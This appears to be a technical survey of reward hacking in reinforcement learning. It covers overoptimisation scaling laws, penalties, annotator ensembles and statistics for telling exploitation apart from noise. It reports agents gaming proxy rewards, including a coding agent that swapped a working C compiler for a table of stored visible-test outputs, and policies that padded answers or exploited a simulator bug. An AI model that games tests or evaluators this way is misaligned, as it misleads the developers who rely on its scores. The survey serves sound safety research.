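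The peak is much harder to predict for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the reinforcement-learning peak is at $d=e\approx2.7$, a divergence of about 7.4. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 moves it to $d=e^3\approx20$, a divergence of about 400. The same change moves the best-of-n peak only from a divergence of 1 to a divergence of 4. A small error in estimating $\beta$ early in a reinforcement-learning run could therefore put the predicted peak far from the real one.

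### What changed the curves

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so agents could optimise them further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as much data made the proxy substantially better, but repeating data four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, and size mattered surprisingly little. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from training. But both reached their peak gold score at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold score was nearly the same.

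Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. It can change the policy in ways that increase the divergence but affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation pressure between methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

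The two constants may also correspond to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent random noise with the same variance as the gold score, and that the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Choosing an answer whose proxy score is one point higher then raises the gold score by half a point on average, however far the search goes, so the proxy overstates the gain but the average gold score never falls. It would fall only with some further problem, such as errors that grow as the policy moves away from the annotator's training data. Gao and colleagues think this mostly explains the $\beta$ term.

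Their formula also predicts what updating the annotator should do. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages with a new annotator for each, and every stage follows the same curve from its own starting point. The final score is then

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k.$$

The last term, the gain from updating, grows with the logarithm of $k$, so going from one stage to two gains as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail at some point because the formula does not hold over very short distances.

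### Later measurements

Some training methods skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the preference comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' preference for long answers did not remove the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

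Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, an annotator trained on $M$ comparisons and a policy allowed a divergence of $K$ can together raise the true score by at most roughly

$$\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log M\}}$$

standard deviations, leaving out a constant for how many possible answers suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, more pressure cannot raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only $\log 10=2.3$ extra nats of divergence.

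They tested the data part of the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. But for the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs testing with reinforcement learning.

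In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Their annotators were language models that compared pairs of stories, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. Policy size mattered more here. When the annotators wrote out their reasoning before choosing, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold score around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The two smaller policies were still near their peak when training ended around step 460. When the annotators chose without writing out their reasoning, larger policies did better.

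This does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal divergence rather than at equal numbers of steps. A larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps, so an experimenter who trains policies of every size for the same number of steps can get a different result from one who trains them to the same divergence.

The gold model can also be wrong. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories began with the same line when the gold score peaked, and few readers would call that good writing. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan did not train a comparison policy on their gold model because a policy optimised hard enough could exploit that model too. A gold score that keeps rising is therefore weaker evidence of real improvement than an exact score that keeps rising.

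### Stopping early and staying close

If the true score rises before it falls, an obvious remedy is to limit how hard the agent optimises the proxy reward. *Early stopping* ends training near the peak of the true score. A *KL penalty* subtracts $\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ from the objective, so that the policy moves away from $\pi_0$ only where the gain in proxy reward outweighs the penalty.

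In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty gave no benefit beyond that of stopping training early. The policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but its gold score at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

The penalised problem has an exact solution, which Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use as their starting point:

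$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose 99% of the starting policy's answers are ordinary and earn a proxy reward of about 1, while 1% use an exploit that earns 6. With $\lambda=2$, the exploit's share rises to 11%. With $\lambda=1$, it rises to 60%, although the divergence from the starting policy is only about 2 nats. So a policy can stay fairly close to its starting point by this measure and still exploit the annotator most of the time.

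The experimenter has to choose $\lambda$. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer best-of-n that picks answers at random, favouring those with higher rewards. When the proxy is wrong, an intermediate setting is best, because there the gain from stronger selection balances the damage from the proxy's errors. Wang and colleagues find a setting by checking a small number of sampled answers against the gold reward. In a proxy-labelled environment this would let the true score influence the agent, so the experimenter should choose $\lambda$ on different episodes from those used for the final evaluation.

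Early stopping raises the same problem. Picking the saved copy with the best true score makes the annotator look better than it would to a developer who can't see that score. It can also change which annotator scores higher. In one of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons, a policy trained with a specially trained annotator peaked at a gold rating of 803 and ended at 501. A policy trained with the same annotator before its special training had a lower peak but ended at 542.

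Tight limits can also prevent real improvement. When Raychev and colleagues used a 50 times weaker term to hold the policy near its starting point, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The decline that the limit is meant to prevent had not yet begun.

### Limiting where the agent goes

The usual KL penalty compares what two policies do in each situation, and this comparison can be misleading in long episodes. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance per step of leaving the path for good, and training raises this to 1%. The divergence at each step is only 0.014 nats, but over 100 steps the chance of leaving rises from about 10% to 63%.

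*Correlated Proxies* therefore compares *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The paper also replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_0})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when the agent often does something that used to be rare. In the example with the 1% exploit, raising the exploit's share from 11% to 60% multiplies the KL divergence by about 12 and the chi-squared divergence by about 35.

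The paper proves a guarantee for proxies that have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. If returns are measured relative to the starting policy and in standard deviations of the per-step rewards, then

$$\text{true gain}\ge\frac1r\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With $r=0.8$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees a true gain. At a divergence of 25, the proxy gain must exceed 3. The guarantee does not cover behaviour that the starting policy never shows.

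The paper tests the method in five settings, including traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations like those of Pan and colleagues. The table gives the median true return of five runs.

| Environment | Starting policy | No limit | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
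| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose simulation, the proxy rewarded spending less on insulin. Under a KL penalty, the agent could still give slightly less insulin at each step, and over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Limiting changes in state occupancy prevented this because the state includes glucose levels.

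The fifth setting was a chatbot whose whole answer counts as one action, so limiting occupancy is the same as limiting actions. Chi-squared did only slightly better than KL here, with 16.94 against 16.81. The results also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because each is shown at its best penalty strength, which can't be chosen without seeing the true score. However, the chi-squared penalty on occupancy tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

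*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an agent that maximises its return under the worst reward function that still has the required correlation with the proxy. In five environments, its worst-case return was higher than that of an agent trained with the occupancy penalty. Like the earlier method, this one needs an estimate of the correlation, which developers who don't know the true reward can only guess.

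### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

An agent can be so cautious that the reward hardly matters. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. On a task where a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling, agents trained on these rewards often did better than the policy that made the recordings, and some beat agents trained on the true reward. Similar results appeared with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

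Part of the explanation is that offline algorithms are pessimistic. They assume a low return for anything the recordings don't cover, so the agent learns to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible. The other part is that the recordings are often biased, because people stop them when something goes wrong.

Li and colleagues show this in a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recordings ended early when the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever, so the longest recordings led to the key. A pessimistic agent treats short recordings as bad, so it went to the key under all three wrong rewards, while an agent that only imitated the recordings failed.

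A high true score from an offline agent is therefore weak evidence about the annotator. Li and colleagues recommend also training on wrong rewards. If an agent trained on zeros does as well as one trained on the annotator's rewards, the data and the algorithm's caution probably explain the score. This protection against wrong rewards can disappear when the recordings are more varied, since the agent then has more familiar situations to choose from. If the recordings favour bad behaviour, even the correct reward may not produce a good agent.

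### More steps for coding agents

Developers also set how hard a coding agent optimises when they decide how many rounds of editing and testing it may use. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 30 programming tasks, from a small data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent could see and run tests of individual features. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

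More search steps did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew. The gap at the 90th percentile was also about 27 percentage points larger for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, which seems to contradict the results of Pan and colleagues. But greater ability helps an agent do the real task as well as find shortcuts. In *SpecBench*, nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the difference came mainly from how well their programs worked. Most of the failures were not deliberate exploits. For example, a typical database program handled each type of query separately but failed when one query combined them.

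The rewards here came from fixed tests, and the agents searched for solutions without further training, so the figures do not transfer directly to a learned annotator. But one run shows how a search can discard a genuine solution. Given the task of building a C compiler, an agent wrote a real one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure used only the visible score, so it selected the table.

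## Deciding whether a gap is exploitation

Anyone who opened the C compiler in *SpecBench* could see that it was a table of stored outputs, but most runs are harder to judge. When the true return falls behind the proxy return, the agent may have found an error in the annotator. But the learning algorithm may also have failed, the rewards may have been too noisy to learn from, or the two returns may be in different units.

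Take an invented case. The starting policy has a true return of 50, and a control run trained on the true reward reaches 100. The test run, trained on the annotator's rewards, ends with a true return of 35 and a proxy return of 140. To decide whether this is exploitation, the experimenter can take six steps:

1. Convert the proxy return to the units of the true return.
2. Compare the test run's true return with those of the starting policy and the control run.
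3. Train a second control on the true reward plus random errors as large as the annotator's.
4. Watch what the agent does when the annotator overrates it most.
5. Score the final policy with other annotators, trained separately.
6. Repeat the test run and the controls with new seeds.

### A common scale

Comparisons between clips don't determine the zero point of an annotator's rewards, and they constrain the unit only weakly. In their Atari work, Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. They found this value by experiment because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards. They therefore counted any rising straight line as perfect agreement when they plotted learned against true reward.

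The simplest conversion uses two policies with known true returns. Suppose the annotator's raw return is 0.2 for the starting policy and 1.2 for the control. Setting these to 50 and 100 gives

$$\hat J_{\text{converted}}=50+50\times\frac{\hat J_{\text{raw}}-0.2}{1.2-0.2}$$

and a raw return of 2.0 for the test run becomes 140. All episodes should have the same length, since an unknown constant in every step's reward would otherwise distort the totals.

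The conversion is unreliable if the annotator barely distinguishes the two reference policies. If it had given the control a raw return of 0.4, the same 2.0 would have been converted to 500. If it had ranked the control below the starting policy, the scale would have been reversed. The experimenter should therefore report the raw returns too.

With language models, each prompt needs its own zero point for reward. When a reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, adding any constant to the rewards for all the answers to that prompt leaves every comparison unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

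### Comparing with the start and two controls

The comparison with the starting policy shows whether training on the proxy did harm. It is also the basis of the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which has an exact form. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy. Let $m^*$ and $\hat m$ be the average true and proxy rewards per step under that policy, and $\sigma^*$ and $\hat\sigma$ their standard deviations. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, so that

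$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_{\pi_0}}\left[\frac{\hat r(s,a)-\hat m}{\hat\sigma}\cdot\frac{r^*(s,a)-m^*}{\sigma^*}\right]=r>0,$$

and reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for it has $J^*(\pi)<J^*(\pi_0)$.

The correlation requirement excludes proxies that were poor from the start. Training on the negative of the true reward would lower the true return, but nobody would call that hacking a reasonable proxy. In the invented case, the true return of 35 is below 50, so the run counts as hacking if the correlation is positive. A run with a true return of 70 would not count, even though it would still be 30 points below the control.

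The experimenter has to measure the correlation on the reference policy, because it can differ under other policies. In the traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short journeys when the cars drive much as people do. Pan and colleagues instead measured the correlation on their own agents' runs, and found it was negative when average speed replaced journey time in the reward.

The choice of reference policy also matters. An Atari agent that starts with random play will probably beat its starting score even if it later exploits the annotator heavily, so a human demonstrator is a more useful reference. A language model usually starts out competent. In the chatbot experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, the gold score fell from 16.37 for the starting policy to 9.16 for the policy trained without any penalty, which was enough to show hacking under the definition even without a control run.

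If the control run on the true reward also ends at 35, the environment or the learning algorithm is probably at fault.

The second control tests whether the size of the annotator's errors alone explains the result. The experimenter takes trajectories from the starting policy, converts the annotator's rewards to the true scale, and subtracts the true reward at each step. They then train an agent on the true reward plus one of these differences, drawn at random at every step. The errors are as large as the annotator's on the starting policy's behaviour, but they no longer depend on what the agent does, so no behaviour can reliably increase reward through them. If this control reaches 90 while the test run ends at 35, random noise of that size can't explain the loss. The errors have to be redrawn at every step because an agent can learn to exploit fixed ones.

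Noise can lower true reward as much as exploitation does. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the models that learned padding and those trained with 15% random noise ended with about the same true reward, so it would not have been possible to tell them apart by that score alone.

### Patterns and what they suggest

| Proxy return | True return | Likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
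| Up | Down | Exploitation, if the control learned and the noisy control did not fall too | Which behaviour earns the extra reward |
| Up | Flat | The agent earns reward for something the true score ignores, or exploitation cancels out real progress | Whether the true score can register improvement |
| Flat | Flat | The agent failed to learn, or nearly everything earns the same reward (saturation) | The control run and the spread of rewards |
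| Up | Up, but below the control | An imprecise annotator, or real work mixed with exploitation | The noisy control and individual episodes |

When the learned reward and the true score both stay flat during training, the absence of a gap is weak evidence that the agent won't exploit the reward model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports no reward hacking by agents trained on a learned approval signal, but those agents did poorly at the task and trained for only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the experiment the paper extends. The paper acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

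The last pattern is the most ambiguous. If the crate robot shelves its crates in 80% of episodes and loops in front of the sensor in the rest, its average true return is 8. A robot that never exploits the sensor but drops every fifth crate also averages 8, so telling them apart requires looking at individual episodes.

The most useful episodes to watch have the largest gap between the converted proxy return and the true return. Watching them can also reveal causes that curves would not show. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a simulator bug that kept the plane stationary at the start of the level while the game continued. These agents earned a high proxy reward, but the simulator needed fixing as well as the reward.

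An experimenter who suspects a particular behaviour can test it directly by scripting it. For example, they can script a crate robot that only loops and have the annotator score it. If the annotator gives it a high reward, looping is a quirk. If not, the agent's reward must come from something else it was doing.

### One annotator's quirk or a shared error

The test run has learned behaviour that one annotator overrates. To check whether others would too, the experimenter separately trains a second annotator, which no agent trains on, and has it score the test run's trajectories. The experimenter then converts these scores using the same two reference policies.

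In the invented case, the first annotator overstates the test run's return by 140 − 35 = 105. If the second annotator gives the run 60, it overstates the return by only 25, and the quirk is mostly the first annotator's own. If it gives 135, it overstates the return by 100, so the error is shared. A rough measure of the shared part is

$$\frac{\hat J_2-J^*}{\hat J_1-J^*},$$

where $\hat J_1$ and $\hat J_2$ are the two annotators' converted returns. This gives 24% in one case and 95% in the other. It is only rough because the second annotator could overrate the run for a different reason, so it is better to use several.

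Even a score of 60 is above the starting policy's 50, so a developer who couldn't see the true score and relied on the second annotator would conclude that the agent had improved slightly.

The way the second annotator is trained determines which errors it can expose. Training it on the same labels with a new seed exposes errors that arose by chance during training. Training it on new clips from the same labeller can also expose gaps in the original data. If the labeller is consistently wrong about something, both annotators will learn the mistake, so exposing it requires training the second annotator on labels from a different labeller.

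Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models vary by chance. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using a different random seed for each. They then fine-tuned each model five times, making 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles accurately. On ordinary test data, the reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones identified the better Reddit summary in 71.4% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

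The differences appeared when one annotator picked the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choice. These are the average scores for the largest annotators on the Reddit task:

| Scored by | A random summary | The chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator that chose it | 0.673 | 2.881 |
| Annotators from the same pretrained model | 0.673 | 2.631 |
| Annotators from other pretrained models | 0.673 | 2.349 |

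Annotators from the same pretrained model reproduced 89% of the apparent gain, and those from other pretrained models reproduced 76%. Annotators that share a pretrained model therefore share more errors, even when only their seeds differ. The real gain could be less than 76% of the apparent gain, because all 25 annotators were trained on the same preference data and may share errors.

### Why agreement proves little

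Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that annotators' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the annotators share. Suppose every annotator scores an answer 8. Its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with every annotator overrating it by 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so nothing computed from them, including how much the annotators disagree, can distinguish the two.

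In a proxy-labelled environment, researchers can use the exact true score to decide whether a gap is exploitation. A gold reward model is a weaker substitute, because two plausible gold models can disagree. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, either of which could have served as the standard of quality. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

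A gold model trained on the annotators' own data is especially likely to miss exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained policies with both a larger model fine-tuned on the same preferences and PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on them. PaLM 2's judgements showed more cases where answers got worse as the policy moved further from its starting point.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without the true score, by measuring how differently they acted from a trusted policy. They graded each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% in the epidemic simulation. Another scored 88.1% in the epidemic simulation and 57.1% on a different traffic task. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies,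 but the mixed results make sense, since a better policy can also act very differently from the trusted one.

### Training on several annotators at once

If most errors are specific to individual annotators, training the agent on a combination of annotators (an *ensemble*) should cancel many of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a design like that of Gao and colleagues. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five annotators, trained from the same pretrained model on the same data but with different random seeds.

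They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose one answer gets scores of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, while another gets five 3s. The average ranks the first answer higher, by 3.4 to 3. The lowest score ranks the second higher, by 3 to 2. The variance penalty also ranks the second higher. With a multiple of 0.5, the first answer gets 3.4 − 0.5 × 7.84 = −0.52, while the second still gets 3 because its scores don't vary.

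In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of reward models with 44 million parameters improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined when the ensemble used the lowest of its members' scores or penalized variance among them, but it did decline when the ensemble averaged the scores and the labels were noisy.

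The decline in gold score was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced it, but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). With a single annotator, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. The main reinforcement-learning results average three seeds, and most of the others use only one.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five annotators. When the agent trained on the average of annotators with correct labels, this variance nearly tripled, but it rose much less with the variance penalty. This suggests the agent trained on the average was moving towards answers that only some annotators overrated.

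Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. In best-of-64 sampling on the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of reward models built on the same pretrained model, and to 90% with an ensemble built on five different ones. In reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, the second kind of ensemble reduced the damage from weakening the KL penalty but did not prevent it. When the penalty was cut from 0.1 to 0.01, the evaluator's score fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the average of five built on different pretrained models.

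They also looked for habits that every member of an ensemble rewarded, and found five:

- In the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The text that Reddit summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries, which the annotators scored for factual accuracy, became shorter.
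- News summaries also contained fewer numbers, leaving less to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble disagree about borderline cases but can all make the same mistake about answers very different from their training data, which are the answers the agent learns to produce.

The two studies define error differently. Coste and colleagues treat the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so if it has learned from people to overrate long answers, long answers count as good. Their wrong labels were also random, so the annotators had no common pattern to learn from them. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which can be wrong in consistent ways, so their result is the better guide for an annotator trained on people's judgements.

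More recent work supports them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, training converges to the policy that is best under the members' average reward. If that average is biased, adding members will not remove the bias. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on judgements from several models at once. Its reward curve was smoother than with one judge, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

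Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much an extra annotator adds. If $J$ annotators have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent annotators. With a correlation of 0.5, four annotators are worth 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2. In their experiments, four real reward models were worth about 1.5. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

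They also tested five annotators, alone and in every combination, on picking answers to mathematics problems. Using all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single annotator (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so these results may not hold for stronger models.

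### False alarms

Selection produces a gap even when the annotator's errors are completely random. Suppose 32 answers are equally good and the annotator's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the highest score will usually have a lucky error, and on average the annotator overrates it by about 2.1. For errors like these, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average overrating of the best of $K$ answers is at most

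$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log K},$$

which is 2.6 here. So in best-of-$n$ sampling, a proxy score above the true score is not enough to show a quirk. The noisy control should use the same number of samples, with one random error per answer.

Measuring the fall from the best point of a run can also cause a false alarm. A curve that fluctuates, including the control's, will usually end below its maximum. The experimenter should calculate the drop from peak to end for the control runs too, and count only the excess over the control's drop.

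Testing more environments raises the chance of finding exploitation where there is none. If each test has a 5% chance of such a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in nine games is $1-0.95^9$, or 37%.

### How many runs are enough

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the final score across runs that differ only in their seed, and $\Delta$ the difference the experimenter wants to detect. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

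$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this calculation to reinforcement learning on language models, where the standard deviation between seeds was about 5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per group, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 99. The standard deviation has to come from independent runs. Fluctuations within one run measure something else.

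The spread between runs varies from one experiment to another. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, it was at most about 1 point, so four runs per group could detect a 2-point difference. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, it was about 4.4 points, larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested. An experimenter therefore needs a few pilot runs to estimate the spread before deciding how many runs the full experiment needs.

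Suppose the spread in the invented case is 30. The test run is 65 points below the control, so four runs of each would be enough to show that the annotator is a worse teacher than the true reward, or slightly more because the formula underestimates the number needed for very small groups. Showing hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it takes many more runs, because the test run must be worse than the starting policy and that difference is only 15 points. The starting policy doesn't vary between seeds, so the experimenter can measure it precisely and the factor of 2 disappears, but the test still needs about 32 runs.

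The formula also assumes that results cluster around their average, but with exploitation they often don't, because some runs find the quirk and others never do. If seven runs score 90 and three score 0, the average is 63, though no run scored near that. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated such two-peaked results in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. When one group had twice the spread of the other, tests that compare ranks gave false alarms more than 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, however many runs there were. Welch's t-test is a safer choice because it allows for unequal spreads. Colas et al. also advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs and permutation tests with fewer than 10.

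When results have two peaks, it is more informative to report how many runs exploited the annotator by a fixed training step. Runs of the same training recipe can also begin hacking at different times, so *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when hacking will begin, forecasts a range of starting steps for each recipe.

It also matters what the experimenter repeats. Fifty agents trained on one annotator can show how often agents exploit that annotator, but they say little about whether the training method usually produces exploitable ones. For that, the experimenter needs several annotators. With $A$ annotators and $R$ agents per annotator, the variance of the overall average is

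$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{A}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{AR},$$

where $\sigma_A$ is the spread between annotators and $\sigma_R$ the spread between agents trained on the same one. If both are 20, fifty agents on one annotator give a standard error of 20.2. The design that McKinney and colleagues used, with five agents on each of ten annotators, gives 6.9 for the same number of agents.

Showing that exploitation is rare takes the most runs. If an agent would exploit the annotator in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ runs all look clean is $(1-p)^n$. In Opryshko and colleagues' experiments, the agent exploited the frozen annotator in one of ten runs with the robot Ant. If the real rate is 10%, an experimenter who does three runs has a 73% chance of seeing no exploitation. Five clean runs can't rule out a rate of 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, and ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 clean runs.

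## How far the results carry over to real training

Real training differs from a proxy-labelled environment in four main ways, and they do not all bias the test's verdict in the same direction.

| Real training | Likely bias in the test's verdict |
|---|---|
| Has no exact true score | Understates the harm, because developers can't tell when the true score has peaked |
| Often retrains the annotator | Overstates how long an exploit lasts, if the test freezes its annotator |
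| Mixes several rewards | Either way, depending on whether the other rewards catch the exploit |
| Starts from agents that already know how graders work | Understates how soon the agent finds a flaw |

The most useful evidence comes from tasks where a learned annotator supplies the reward and a separate check records success.

### Web and computer-use agents

WebRL (2024) trained language models to use copies of real websites, with a learned judge deciding whether each attempt had succeeded. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) tested WebRL's 8-billion-parameter agent on the 165 tasks in the WebArena-Lite benchmark. The agent completed 38.8%, compared with 20.6% for the same base model after imitation training alone. Training with a learned judge can therefore produce real gains, but the benchmark success rate alone can't show whether the judge also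 overrated the agent.

Later projects used general vision-language models, which take both images and text, as judges. *Weblica* (2026) used GPT-4o, whose verdicts agreed with people's 88% of the time. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on live websites with GPT-4.1 as the judge, at about $545 per run. To save money, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4.1, which matched its verdicts 89.8% of the time. When they used the small model without this training, the agent earned more reward but did much worse in evaluation.

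Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B to work in a web browser, a presentation program and an operating system. They scored every training attempt twice, once with the judge that supplied the reward and once with the programmed rules of OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-use agents. The table shows how the scores changed over 75 training steps, in percentage points, and the average success rate on separate test tasks, also measured by the rules.

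| Source of the reward | Change in proxy success | Change in checked success | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules (control) | +16.0 | +16.0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | 25.6% |

CUAJudge's pass rate started 7.4 points below the pass rate under the rules and ended 17.7 points above it. This shift would have been hard to predict from CUAJudge's accuracy on existing recordings. On *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a set of web-agent recordings, 75% of the attempts it accepted were real successes. The figures for SeekJudge and OS-Themis were similar, at 74% and 73%, but their pass rates rose only 4.2 and 2.9 points more than the pass rates under the rules.

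SeekJudge had an advantage in this comparison because Wan and colleagues had calibrated its scores on about 1,000 attempts labelled by the same rules. The rules are also sometimes wrong. In a separate comparison, a judge built on OpenAI's Codex disagreed with programmed rules on 71 attempts, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from which agreed with the judge on 48 of them. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator(PAE)* (2024) reports the opposite error in about half of one agent's successes on two WebArena sites, which were false because the agent had guessed "no" or "N/A" on tasks that happened to be impossible.

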